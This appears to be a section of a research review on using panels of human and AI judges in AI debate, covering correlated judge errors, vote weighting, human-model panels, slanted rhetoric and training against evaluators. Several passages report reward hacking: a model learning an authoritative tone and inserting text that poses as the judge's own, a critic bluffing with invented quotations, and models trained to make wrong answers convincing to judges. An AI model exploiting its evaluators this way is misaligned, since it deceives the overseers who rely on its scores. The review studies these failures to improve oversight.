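Panels do best when their members are about equally good and don't share all their errors. Favoritism is one error that judges may not share. On one of the datasets used by Verga and colleagues, each model that served as a judge inflated its own score more than the other judges did. Two judges from other developers can outvote a judge that favors itself. On the Colombian law questions, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, so the weaker models could outvote the strongest one.

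A panel can do better than its best member even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so they counted as only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still did better than every individual judge. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so a new model family added more independence than a new prompt.

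Relying on the best judge also requires knowing in advance which one it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of Kohli's nine judges on RewardBench and SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, while the panel was right 72.0% of the time. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4 was the best at grading solutions as right or wrong but only ninth at rating the quality of conversations. Someone who can test judges on questions much like the real ones may do as well with a single judge as with a panel. Without such a test, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad judge. In AI debate, the test would have to use easier questions than the real ones, and the ranking of judges might not carry over.

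### Whether better weights can recover the loss

If some judges are better than others, or repeat one another's mistakes, a weighted vote might do better than a simple majority. Kohli tried three kinds of weights and measured how much of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent panel each kind closed.

Weighting judges by accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without an answer key. It made the panel slightly worse on MNLI but closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. Kohli's conclusion that established methods close at most 11% comes from that result. The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points, so Kohli set it aside as unstable.

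These poor results have several causes. On MNLI the nine judges had similar accuracy, between 64% and 72%, so weighting by accuracy changed little, and no set of weights can produce the right answer when every judge is wrong. Dawid–Skene assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, so judges who share a mistake look reliable. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, warn that ignoring dependence between judges' errors can make the combined verdict confidently wrong.

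Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is somewhat stronger than the results support. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The votes therefore contained more usable information than the three methods extracted, though using it would have required knowing which judge was best.

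In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the truth from influences that mislead several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. Their method uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It then treats one of these factors as true quality and weights the judges by how strongly their scores follow it. A second version, for yes-or-no judgments, compares three groups of judges that appear to be linked only through these factors.

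Across 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges, the method reduced error by up to 26.8%. Kohli gives the figure as 25%, citing a 2025 workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*. The 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on a dataset of numerical scores, where averaging is a more natural choice. Relative to the average, the reduction was about 9%. On the six datasets where judges chose between two options, which are more relevant to debate, the second version always beat majority voting, by between 3 and 21 percentage points.

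These gains don't contradict Kohli's results. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared their method with other ways of pooling, not with the best judge. They also used weaker judges and graded scores, which contain more information than votes. Kohli argues that the method would face the same limit on his panel, but he did not test it there.

The method's main weakness is how it identifies which hidden factor is quality. By default it picks the strongest one, assuming that quality influences judges more than anything else they have in common. A falsehood that persuades nearly every judge could break that assumption, and the method would then give more weight to the judges it persuaded most. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human-rated items. For debate, those items would need to include the kinds of lies that fool the panel.

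Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:", which some models mistake for correct solutions. A majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the type. Their method rejected every answer of two of the six types but still accepted between 37% and 50% of the other four, so it can't reliably correct mistakes that most of a panel makes.

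Choosing different judges may help more than reweighting the same ones. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models. The panel of the most accurate individual models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with models that ranked 15th or lower could raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and make the panel's errors more varied, since the top models had made the same mistakes. But Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, so some of this small gain is probably luck.

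### What a debate might change

Model judges in these studies made the same mistakes without anyone trying to mislead them. A debate could reduce this overlap if the honest debater points out a fact that most of the models overlooked, or increase it if a persuasive lie brings judges who started with different guesses to the same wrong answer. In one of the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a Qwen model that had been assigned a mistaken belief was right 30.7% of the time before the debate and 4.1% afterward, so a panel of such judges would be wrong together on almost every debate.

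Error correlation can rise even when a debate makes every judge more accurate, so it cannot show on its own whether the debate helped. Suppose that all judges are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and that each judge independently errs on 20% of the rest. The error correlation is then 0.29, and nine judges provide 2.7 effective votes. Now suppose a debate cuts the independent error rate to 5% but doesn't change the shared errors. The correlation rises to 0.66 and the effective votes fall to 1.4, but a single judge's accuracy rises from 72% to 85.5%, and a nine-judge panel's accuracy rises from 88% to 90%. The correlation rises because the debate removes only independent errors, most of which a vote would have corrected anyway.

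No published study appears to have measured the error correlation of judges before and after they read a debate between two opposing sides. The closest measurement is in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), in which groups of three models answered a question and then debated it with one another. After twelve rounds, each group had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 when the models reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion improved little on a vote over the first answers, and it consistently increased the number of cases in which all three models agreed on a wrong answer.

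*SLMJury* also found no benefit when judges debated one another. In groups of three, judges criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every group ended up less accurate than its strongest member alone. The best group lost 0.77 points, and the best group of different models lost 3.29.

These models were trying to persuade one another, but the judges of an AI debate can read the same arguments and vote without conferring. Researchers could test how the arguments affect shared errors by having several models without assigned beliefs judge each question before and after reading the same debate. The most useful result would be the share of questions that most judges get wrong, since a majority vote can't correct those errors.

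## Combining human and model judgments

Model judges share so many mistakes that adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Adding people might help more, but only if people and models misjudge different debates.

A panel's designers can pool votes that people and models cast separately, let people and models confer before deciding, or send each case to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. Pooling votes and dividing up cases have each done better than people alone and models alone, but only on tasks where nobody was trying to deceive the judges.

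### What a second kind of judge has to add

Suppose Ruth and an AI model judge the same 100 debates, and each is right on 80. When they disagree, neither can outvote the other, so the panel follows the more confident judge. Suppose that judge is right in three out of four disagreements.

| | Separate errors | Independent errors | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Only one right | 40 | 32 | 0 |
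| Both wrong | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Panel right | 90 | 88 | 80 |

If the two judges err on different debates, they disagree on 40 debates and are both right on the rest. The panel gets 30 of those 40 right, for a total of 90 correct verdicts. If the judges err on the same debates, they never disagree, so no rule for choosing between their verdicts can improve accuracy.

If the judges disagree on a share d of debates, and the more confident one is right in a share c of those, the gain over either judge alone is

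d × (c − ½)

Disagreement is therefore useful only if the more confident judge is right more than half the time when the two disagree. This share, c, could fall below one half if lies make the judges they fool very confident. At c = ¼, the pair whose errors fall on different debates would be right on only 70 debates, ten fewer than either judge alone.

When one judge is better than the other, the threshold rises from ½ to the share of disagreements in which the better judge is right, which can be high. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief was right 90.4% of the time after reading a debate, and individual people were right 57.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in 87% of their disagreements. Adding the person's vote would then improve on the model's verdicts only if confidence identified the right judge in more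 than 87% of disagreements.

### Whether the same debates mislead people and models

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which people and GPT-4o judged debates about the same COVID-19 claims. People were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, and they gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 58% of the time.

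These figures imply that both judges were wrong in about 14% of debates, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.24, lower than the average of 0.39 that Kohli found between models on sentence pairs. A referee who always sided with the right judge when the two disagreed would have been right in 86% of debates, and one who did so in three out of four disagreements would have been right in 78%.

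This rough calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same sessions. The human judges could question the debaters, so the model probably read a different exchange about the same claim. People and models that read the same transcript might share more errors than these judges did.

When GPT-4o was given personas that copied participants' demographic details and views on COVID-19, it was more accurate than people but agreed with them only 66.1% of the time, which implies an error correlation of about 0.13. Copying people's backgrounds evidently did not reproduce their mistakes. A panel of such personas may judge well, but it can't show which lies would fool the people it imitates.

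After a debate, people with mainstream views were about as accurate (71.1%) as skeptics (69.0%). Both groups gained about seven points over their first answers. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for skeptics. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with skeptics slightly more often (70.4%) than with the mainstream group (65.5%), but this gap could be due to chance. The study also included climate claims, but only models judged those, so they provide no evidence about errors that people and models share.

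### Pooling votes cast separately

No published study appears to have pooled independent human and model votes on the same adversarial debates. Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates on the same claims, but pooled the human votes and the model votes separately.

The closest substitute is a task without debaters. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models to rate how likely news headlines about age, gender or ethnicity were to be real, and compared their ratings with those people had given the same headlines in an earlier study. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the earlier researchers had swapped the group for its counterpart, so that a finding about men became one about women. Individual people were right 55% of the time on average, and every model did better than that.

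Both people and models found good news about White people more believable than good news about African Americans, and the models' bias was larger on average. People also tended to believe headlines about age and doubt headlines about ethnicity, whatever the headlines reported, so they often gave similar ratings to a headline and its opposite. The models mostly avoided this inconsistency, except on gender, where they resembled people.

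Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic to measure how much judges' errors overlap. Q is 0 when two judges err independently and 1 when one judge errs only where the other also does. It averaged 0.86 among models, 0.39 among people and 0.55 in mixed crowds. The COVID-19 figures above give a Q of about 0.49 between people and GPT-4o, so overlap seems similar in the two tasks.

The table gives the accuracy of crowds of eight. The last column shows results for ExpertiseTrees, a method that learned how much weight to give each member, with separate weights for age, gender and ethnicity where that helped.

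| Crowd | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models with the best benchmark scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With a simple average, adding people to randomly chosen models did not improve on the models alone, because the lower accuracy of the human ratings roughly offset the benefit of their variety. The mixed crowd also kept the ethnic bias, as expected when humans and models share it. With learned weights, the best mixed crowd was about six points more accurate than the best all-human or all-model crowd, and its remaining ethnic bias was no longer statistically significant.

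The method learned those weights from headlines whose status was known, and Abels and Lenaerts tested it only on other headlines. A debate panel would have to learn its weights on easier questions with known answers, and, like a ranking of single judges, those weights might not carry over to the real questions. The headline results do show that putting people and models on one panel is not enough, and that the panel also needs a way to decide when to rely on which members.

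### Letting people and models confer

To test conferring directly, Carro and colleagues had 105 people each read a debate, give a verdict and then chat with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned each model one of the two rival claims to argue for, and did not tell participants what they were talking to. The models' opening arguments were written in advance, and each contribution was limited to 50 words.

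People's accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the chat. During the chat, nine people switched to the true claim and six switched away from it, a difference that could easily be chance. Average confidence meanwhile rose from 71% to 76%. The chats among people had much the same outcome, with accuracy staying flat and confidence rising.

Because the models were assigned sides, this arrangement is closer to a second debate than to a mixed panel. On a real panel, agreement between two models that reached their verdicts independently would give the person useful information. Here the models had to argue opposite sides, so the person mostly heard the same two cases again from new speakers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people benefit from learning what models concluded.

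The models did give their own verdicts, which are more informative. The reported percentages fit 86 rooms. After the debate but before the chat, the two models agreed in 29 of these rooms, despite their opposite instructions, and were right in 28 of the 29. After the chat, they again agreed in 29 rooms but were right in only 20. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct verdict after the chat than before it.

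Carro and colleagues did not count the three verdicts in each room as a vote, but the accuracy of a majority vote can be roughly estimated. The person's vote decides when the two models disagree. If people were about equally accurate in every room, the majority would have been right about 69% of the time before the chat and 61% after it, even though the people themselves became slightly more accurate. This suggests that it is better to collect the votes before anyone talks, although there were few rooms and the 69% may not hold for questions whose answers the models did not learn in training.

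### Sending each case to the likelier judge

A model that is better than people overall may still be worse on some cases. If the model can identify those cases, people can decide them without lowering accuracy on the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model.

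The researchers ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it searched the web for evidence and gave a rating. They took the most common rating as the model's verdict and the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence, and their majority verdict replaced the model's.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
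|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Same, but people saw evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The combination beat both people and the AI because people, though less accurate overall, were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. As the table shows, people decided these 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, which adds 1.6 points to the AI's overall accuracy. Majority voting also helped, since individuals who saw the AI's evidence were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, more than nine points below their majority vote.

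Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so part of the first gain may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Practice may have contributed to the 84.5%, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

In AI debate, the main worry would be the cases the model decides without human review. Jain and colleagues' AI rater was wrong on roughly 125 of the sentences it was confident about. Those sentences account for about three quarters of the errors left in the best combination, and no person looked at them. A dishonest debater could win under such a system just by making the model confident in the wrong answer, because the case would then never reach a person. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases would at least show how often the model is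 confidently wrong.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the threshold with a formal guarantee. Their judges are models that compare two AI responses and aim to pick the one most people prefer. The user chooses a target, such as 80% agreement, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method tests thresholds on several hundred comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as the data still rule out, at the chosen risk, true agreement below the target.

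This requires a margin of safety. If 100 of the human-judged comparisons pass a given threshold, the model may disagree with people on at most 14 of them. With 15 disagreements, the observed agreement would still be 85%, but a judge whose true agreement is only 80% would reach at least 85% by chance about 13% of the time, more than the accepted 10%.

The guarantee holds whatever measure of confidence the judge uses, but a poor measure leaves more cases undecided. Asking models for their confidence produced answers that were far too high. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of several people's past preferences, had it predict how each would choose, and averaged the predictions. For GPT-4, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement by about half.

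A cheap model judges each case first, and the case goes to a stronger model only if the cheap one has low confidence in its verdict. If the strongest model also has low confidence, the system gives no verdict. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, the system decided 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of these decisions. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Raising the target for agreement to 85% reduced the share of cases decided to 63.2%, and the system met that target in 91% of 1,000 trials, consistent with its guarantee.

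Two of the method's limits matter for debate. It guarantees only agreement with people, so a model that shares a popular misconception would still pass. It also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the responses came from models not represented in those earlier cases. That is reassuring about ordinary change, but a debater trained against the judge would be a harder test.

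The system also leaves its hardest cases undecided, and people could judge those instead. People agreed with one another less on these cases than on the rest (81.5% against 90.2%), so a panel would suit them better than a single person.

### When people see the model's verdict first

All of these gains depend on people making errors independently of the model. Suppose Ruth, whose errors were independent of the model's, now sees its verdict before she votes and adopts it in half of the debates. She is still right on 80 out of 100, so her accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But the debates that both get wrong rise from 4 to 12, and their disagreements fall from 32 to 16. When the two agree, they are now wrong 14% of the time instead of 6%, and following the more confident judge gains 4 debates instead of 8.

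UK AISI lists as an open problem whether people who rate AI output with help from weaker AI systems tend to ignore that help or follow it too closely. Jain and colleagues found both tendencies. On the low-confidence sentences, they showed different groups different parts of the AI rater's work. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had rated correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences it had rated wrongly, they did significantly worse than people without help. The two effects canceled out, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

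Showing people only the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, without telling them its conclusion, worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

Another group saw two complete arguments from the AI, one for each verdict, similar to a single-round debate. This prevented over-reliance but removed the benefit of the AI's help, and people did about as well as with no help. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display was twice as long as any other, so many people may have skipped it.

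A model that argues for an answer can influence people more than one that only displays a verdict. In 140 of the consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims, the person began with the right answer and the consultant was assigned to argue for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these sessions ended with the right answer. When the person began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% ended with the right answer. People were therefore better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice. They had all recorded a verdict before the conversation, so committing to an answer did not keep them from being misled. Early verdicts protect a panel from this influence only if the panel counts them instead of the revised verdicts.

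The best kind of help may also change as people gain experience. In a later round of the DeepMind experiments, individual raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. The AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

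## Arguments written or trained to win the judges over

A vote corrects mistakes that judges make by accident, but an argument designed to persuade may lead most of them into the same mistake. In most experiments so far, the debaters argued for the side they were given. Other researchers have planted misleading rhetoric in debates, or trained models against their evaluators until the models found the evaluators' weak points. The results suggest that such arguments often work on most judges at once. But no published study appears to have trained debaters against a panel of different judges, so the evidence about AI debate is still indirect.

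### Slanted debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

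Four of the 68 debates were ordinary. In each of the other 64, one side argued in a slanted style that exploited one of four tendencies: sticking with the first account one hears (anchoring), overlooking logical fallacies, trusting technical jargon, and mistaking a longer argument for a better one. The slanted side was true in half of the 64 and false in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of arguing for the truth.

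People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side was slanted and 49.7% when the other side was. The average shift toward the slanted side was half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each style. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a slanted style can shift verdicts, but it doesn't show which style shifts them most.

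Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the slanted side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one of those judges. This isn't a typical sample of rhetoric, but training debaters to win would also favor rhetoric that works.

### What a vote would do with a common push

Liu and colleagues did not pool their judges' verdicts, but Condorcet's formula can illustrate the effect of pooling. Across all the debates, people were right about 52% of the time. Suppose that a slant on the false side lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 43.4%. The accuracy of a seven-judge panel then falls from 54% to 36%, about twice the drop for a single judge. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate judges.

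| One judge, no slant | One judge, false side slanted | Seven judges, no slant | Seven judges, false side slanted | Panel's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.0% | 43.4% | 54.4% | 35.8% | 18.6 points |
| 72.0% | 63.4% | 89.8% | 77.3% | 12.5 points |
| 90.0% | 81.4% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 2.3 points |

Voting increases the effect of slanted arguments on the verdict when judges are barely better than chance, and removes most of it when they are reliable. The effect is about the same with or without voting when a single judge's accuracy without the slant is roughly 78%.

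The illustration assumes that the slant affects all judges and all debates equally. If some judges resist it and others give way more, a randomly drawn panel does just as badly as long as the average effect stays the same, although designers who could identify the resistant judges could choose them. Differences between debates matter more. Suppose the slant causes a 43-point drop in one debate out of five and none in the rest, which gives the same average. The panel then falls from 54.4% to 43.5%, and pooling adds little to the damage.

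The data that Liu and colleagues released could help show which picture is closer to the truth. On average, about 4.6 people judged each slanted debate, which is too few to measure how much the slant swayed judges in any one debate, but across all 64 there are several hundred pairs of people who read the same transcript. Researchers could count how often both members of a pair chose the slanted side, and could group the judges into small panels after the fact. They couldn't learn how a particular person would have judged the same debate without the slant, because each person saw only one version.

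### Six model judges on the same debates

The six AI judges gave verdicts on all 68 debates, so their votes can be counted directly. Ties count as half right.

| Debates | One model judge | Majority of six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (4) | 54% | 50% |
| True side slanted (32) | 78% | 92% |
| False side slanted (32) | 28% | 9% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of slanted rhetoric on models, because the same six judges had screened the debates. On average, about 1.5 of the six changed sides, not much more than the one the screen required. Testing models that took no part in the screening would give a fairer estimate.

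The count still shows how few votes a slant has to change. On two of the four stories, the models split three to three over the ordinary debate, so one changed vote turned a tie into a wrong verdict. A slant won over a whole panel that had been mostly right only once, when jargon in a debate about a missing school trophy reduced the number of correct judges from five to none. Another jargon-heavy version of that debate changed only one judge's vote.

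### Whether judges resist a slant they notice

There is some evidence that judges who notice a slant discount it. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked people whether either side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly named the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014).

But people answered this question after they had voted, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of those who judged an ordinary debate also reported bias. Even if noticing a slant makes people resist it, too few people notice. At these rates, about 85% of a panel would have to notice the slant before the slanted side stopped getting more than half of the votes.

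People who identified the slanted side were only slightly more accurate than the others (52.3% versus 51.2%), probably because discounting a slant hurts accuracy when the true side is using it. Noticing slanted rhetoric would make falsehoods win less often only if liars used it more than honest debaters. Training may well teach it to both, since the same model usually plays both sides. Whether two slants would cancel out is unknown, because only one side ever used one in this experiment.

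Choosing judges by experience would not have helped much either, because people who were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as anyone else. Weighting judges by confidence would probably have strengthened the slant. The odds of choosing the slanted side rose by 19% with each step on a seven-point confidence scale (p = .048), and the most confident people were right less than half the time.

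### Speaking order as a shared error

Speaking order seemed to matter more than slant. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, compared with 75% and 32% in the ordinary debates. This pattern looks like the bias toward the first speaker that some small model judges shared.

However, the gap may instead be due to differences in difficulty between the stories. The true side always spoke first in two stories, and the false side always spoke first in the other two, which may have been harder. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair but 51% and 29% on the second. Liu and colleagues say that balancing the order removed any confounding, but four stories are too few for differences in difficulty to average out.

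The model judges' verdicts are weak evidence that speaking order affected people's choices. In the four ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the models did so in only 9 of 24 verdicts. The first speakers' cases were therefore not obviously stronger, at least to a model.

If the effect is real, a panel's designers can counter it because they control the speaking order. Suppose seven judges all read the same debate. At the measured rates, their majority is right 77% of the time if the true side speaks first and 31% of the time if it speaks second. If the debaters instead argue the question twice, once in each order, and each judge reads one version at random, the majority is right about 54% of the time, regardless of which side would have spoken first in a single debate.

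Average accuracy hardly changes, but a liar who speaks first now wins 46% of the time instead of 69%. Random order makes the judges' errors individual rather than shared, so a larger panel can gradually outvote them. With judges this weak, a panel would need about 1,700 of them to reach 95% accuracy. The second debate also takes extra work, because the speakers answer each other and swapping their existing speeches wouldn't make sense.

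Majority voting does not help when a story misleads most readers. In the story about a missing briefcase, 29% of those who explained their verdicts were right, and a panel of seven with that accuracy would be right only 11% of the time. Voting works better for the story of a stolen diamond necklace. The thief's heels had left marks in the carpet, but the false side could point to a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Of 50 people who explained their verdicts, 34 relied on physical evidence, and 29 of those were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were. A panel of seven with the group's overall accuracy of 66% would be right 82% of the time, because most people noticed the physical evidence that the others had missed.

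### What happened to ensembles of reward models

Deliberately adding rhetoric to arguments shows what sways judges, but it doesn't show what a debater would learn to do in training. The longest record of training against several evaluators comes from work on reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. The model being trained can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Judge hacking is the same behavior in a debate.

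*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tries to prevent overoptimization by training several reward models and combining their scores. It compares three rules: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores vary. The invented scores below show how each rule treats a sound answer and two flawed ones.

| Rule | Sound answer (4, 4, 4) | Flaw that fools one model (9, 2, 2) | Flaw that fools all three (9, 8, 8) |
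|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Lowest score | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |

Averaging the scores can reward an answer that only one model overrates, if that model overrates it by enough. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. On a debate panel, the closest equivalent is requiring a unanimous verdict. When every member overrates a flawed answer, that answer wins by a wide margin under all three rules.

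Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They trained five language models from scratch on the same kind of data, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the sample of text it sees. From each, they made five reward models, again varying only the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But once a model had been trained to score well with one of them, the reward models disagreed more about its answers, especially if they came from different original models.

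That disagreement makes an ensemble useful. Ensembles of five reward models resisted exploitation better than single ones, and they did best when each member came from a different original model. Even these ensembles had shared weaknesses that models learned to exploit during training. Summaries became too short when models were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for summary quality, and assistants overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Training against an ensemble leads toward the model that best satisfies its average score, which includes any bias the members share.

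This history supports choosing debate judges with different origins over using copies of one judge. It also suggests that a panel can look diverse on ordinary debates and still share a weakness that only training reveals.

### When averaging comes with a guarantee

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an average can offer. In their simplest model, judge j's error in scoring an answer is

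e_j = c + u_j

where c is the part that all judges share and u_j is the judge's own. With J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J
expected disagreement among judges = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Any error that all the judges share remains after averaging and doesn't show up as disagreement. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all of them overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that you can't tell which is true from the scores alone. That takes outside evidence, such as a checked answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

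Judges can share a large part of their errors. In the panel of 32 models that Li and colleagues studied, averaging the judges would leave between 34% and 44% of the variation in their deviations from human labels. If their deviations were unrelated, it would leave about 3%.

The guarantee concerns a model that writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Apart from any constant error on the question, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

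√(2v × ln K)

where v measures the spread of the average error. Take one judge's typical error as the unit, so v is 1 for a single judge. With 16 candidate answers, the bound is 2.4 units. For seven judges with an error correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine models, v is 0.48 and the bound falls to 1.6. But it climbs back to 2.4 once the model can choose among about 330 answers. A panel therefore buys protection against a longer search, but not an unlimited one.

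The guarantee also requires that very large errors be rare. It extends to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors meet the same conditions at every step. Afrin and Shihab say it doesn't cover training in which those conditions fail. Debate training could easily be such a case, because each debater keeps adapting to the judge and to its opponent.

Their test on real models found a modest benefit. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and reward models chose among them. Averaging five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one, and it clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. More elaborate weighting did not reliably beat a plain average. The five-model average still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer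 among the 32 candidates.

### Training against three judges at once

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the closest test of training against a panel of judges, though it involved no debate. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without room to reason, so most of its answers were wrong. Zhou then trained the model to produce answers that judges accepted. The judges saw each answer and its explanation but had no answer key.

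When the model trained against its own verdicts, its wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. After training, judges from three model families newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and nearly half of these (117) were on problems where none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. The model was trained only on its own verdicts, so it must have found errors that the other families shared.

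Zhou then used the strictest voting rule, rewarding answers only when judges from all three families accepted them. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%, while the model's true accuracy stayed the same. A larger Qwen judge that played no part in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. It is not a fully independent check, because one of the three training judges was also a Qwen model.

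Requiring a judge to write down its own answer before assessing the one in front of it worked far better than adding judges. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. But it could solve 93% of these problems itself. A weaker judge did worse on programming problems when it had to commit to an answer first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore of little use for debate, which is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

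Zhou treats debate as a separate case because an opponent can point out the error, though whether that is enough depends on what the opponent learns.

### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an opponent can help a great deal. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model, called Alice, on competition mathematics. In the basic version, Alice wrote a solution and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a copy of Alice, called Bob, criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge had no access to the correct answers in either version.

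Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice kept most of her gains in accuracy. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The small difference in peaks matters less than the lasting accuracy, because on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

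This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that training will lead debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. Limits of up to 150 words stopped Bob from winning through length, but they also kept him from explaining subtle errors fully. Against a deliberately weakened judge, Bob bluffed even within the limit and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply improved the judge's verdicts.

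Honest persuasion was harder to learn. Bob learned to classify solutions well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for correct classifications, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can classify solutions correctly may still fail to convince the judge, which counts against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

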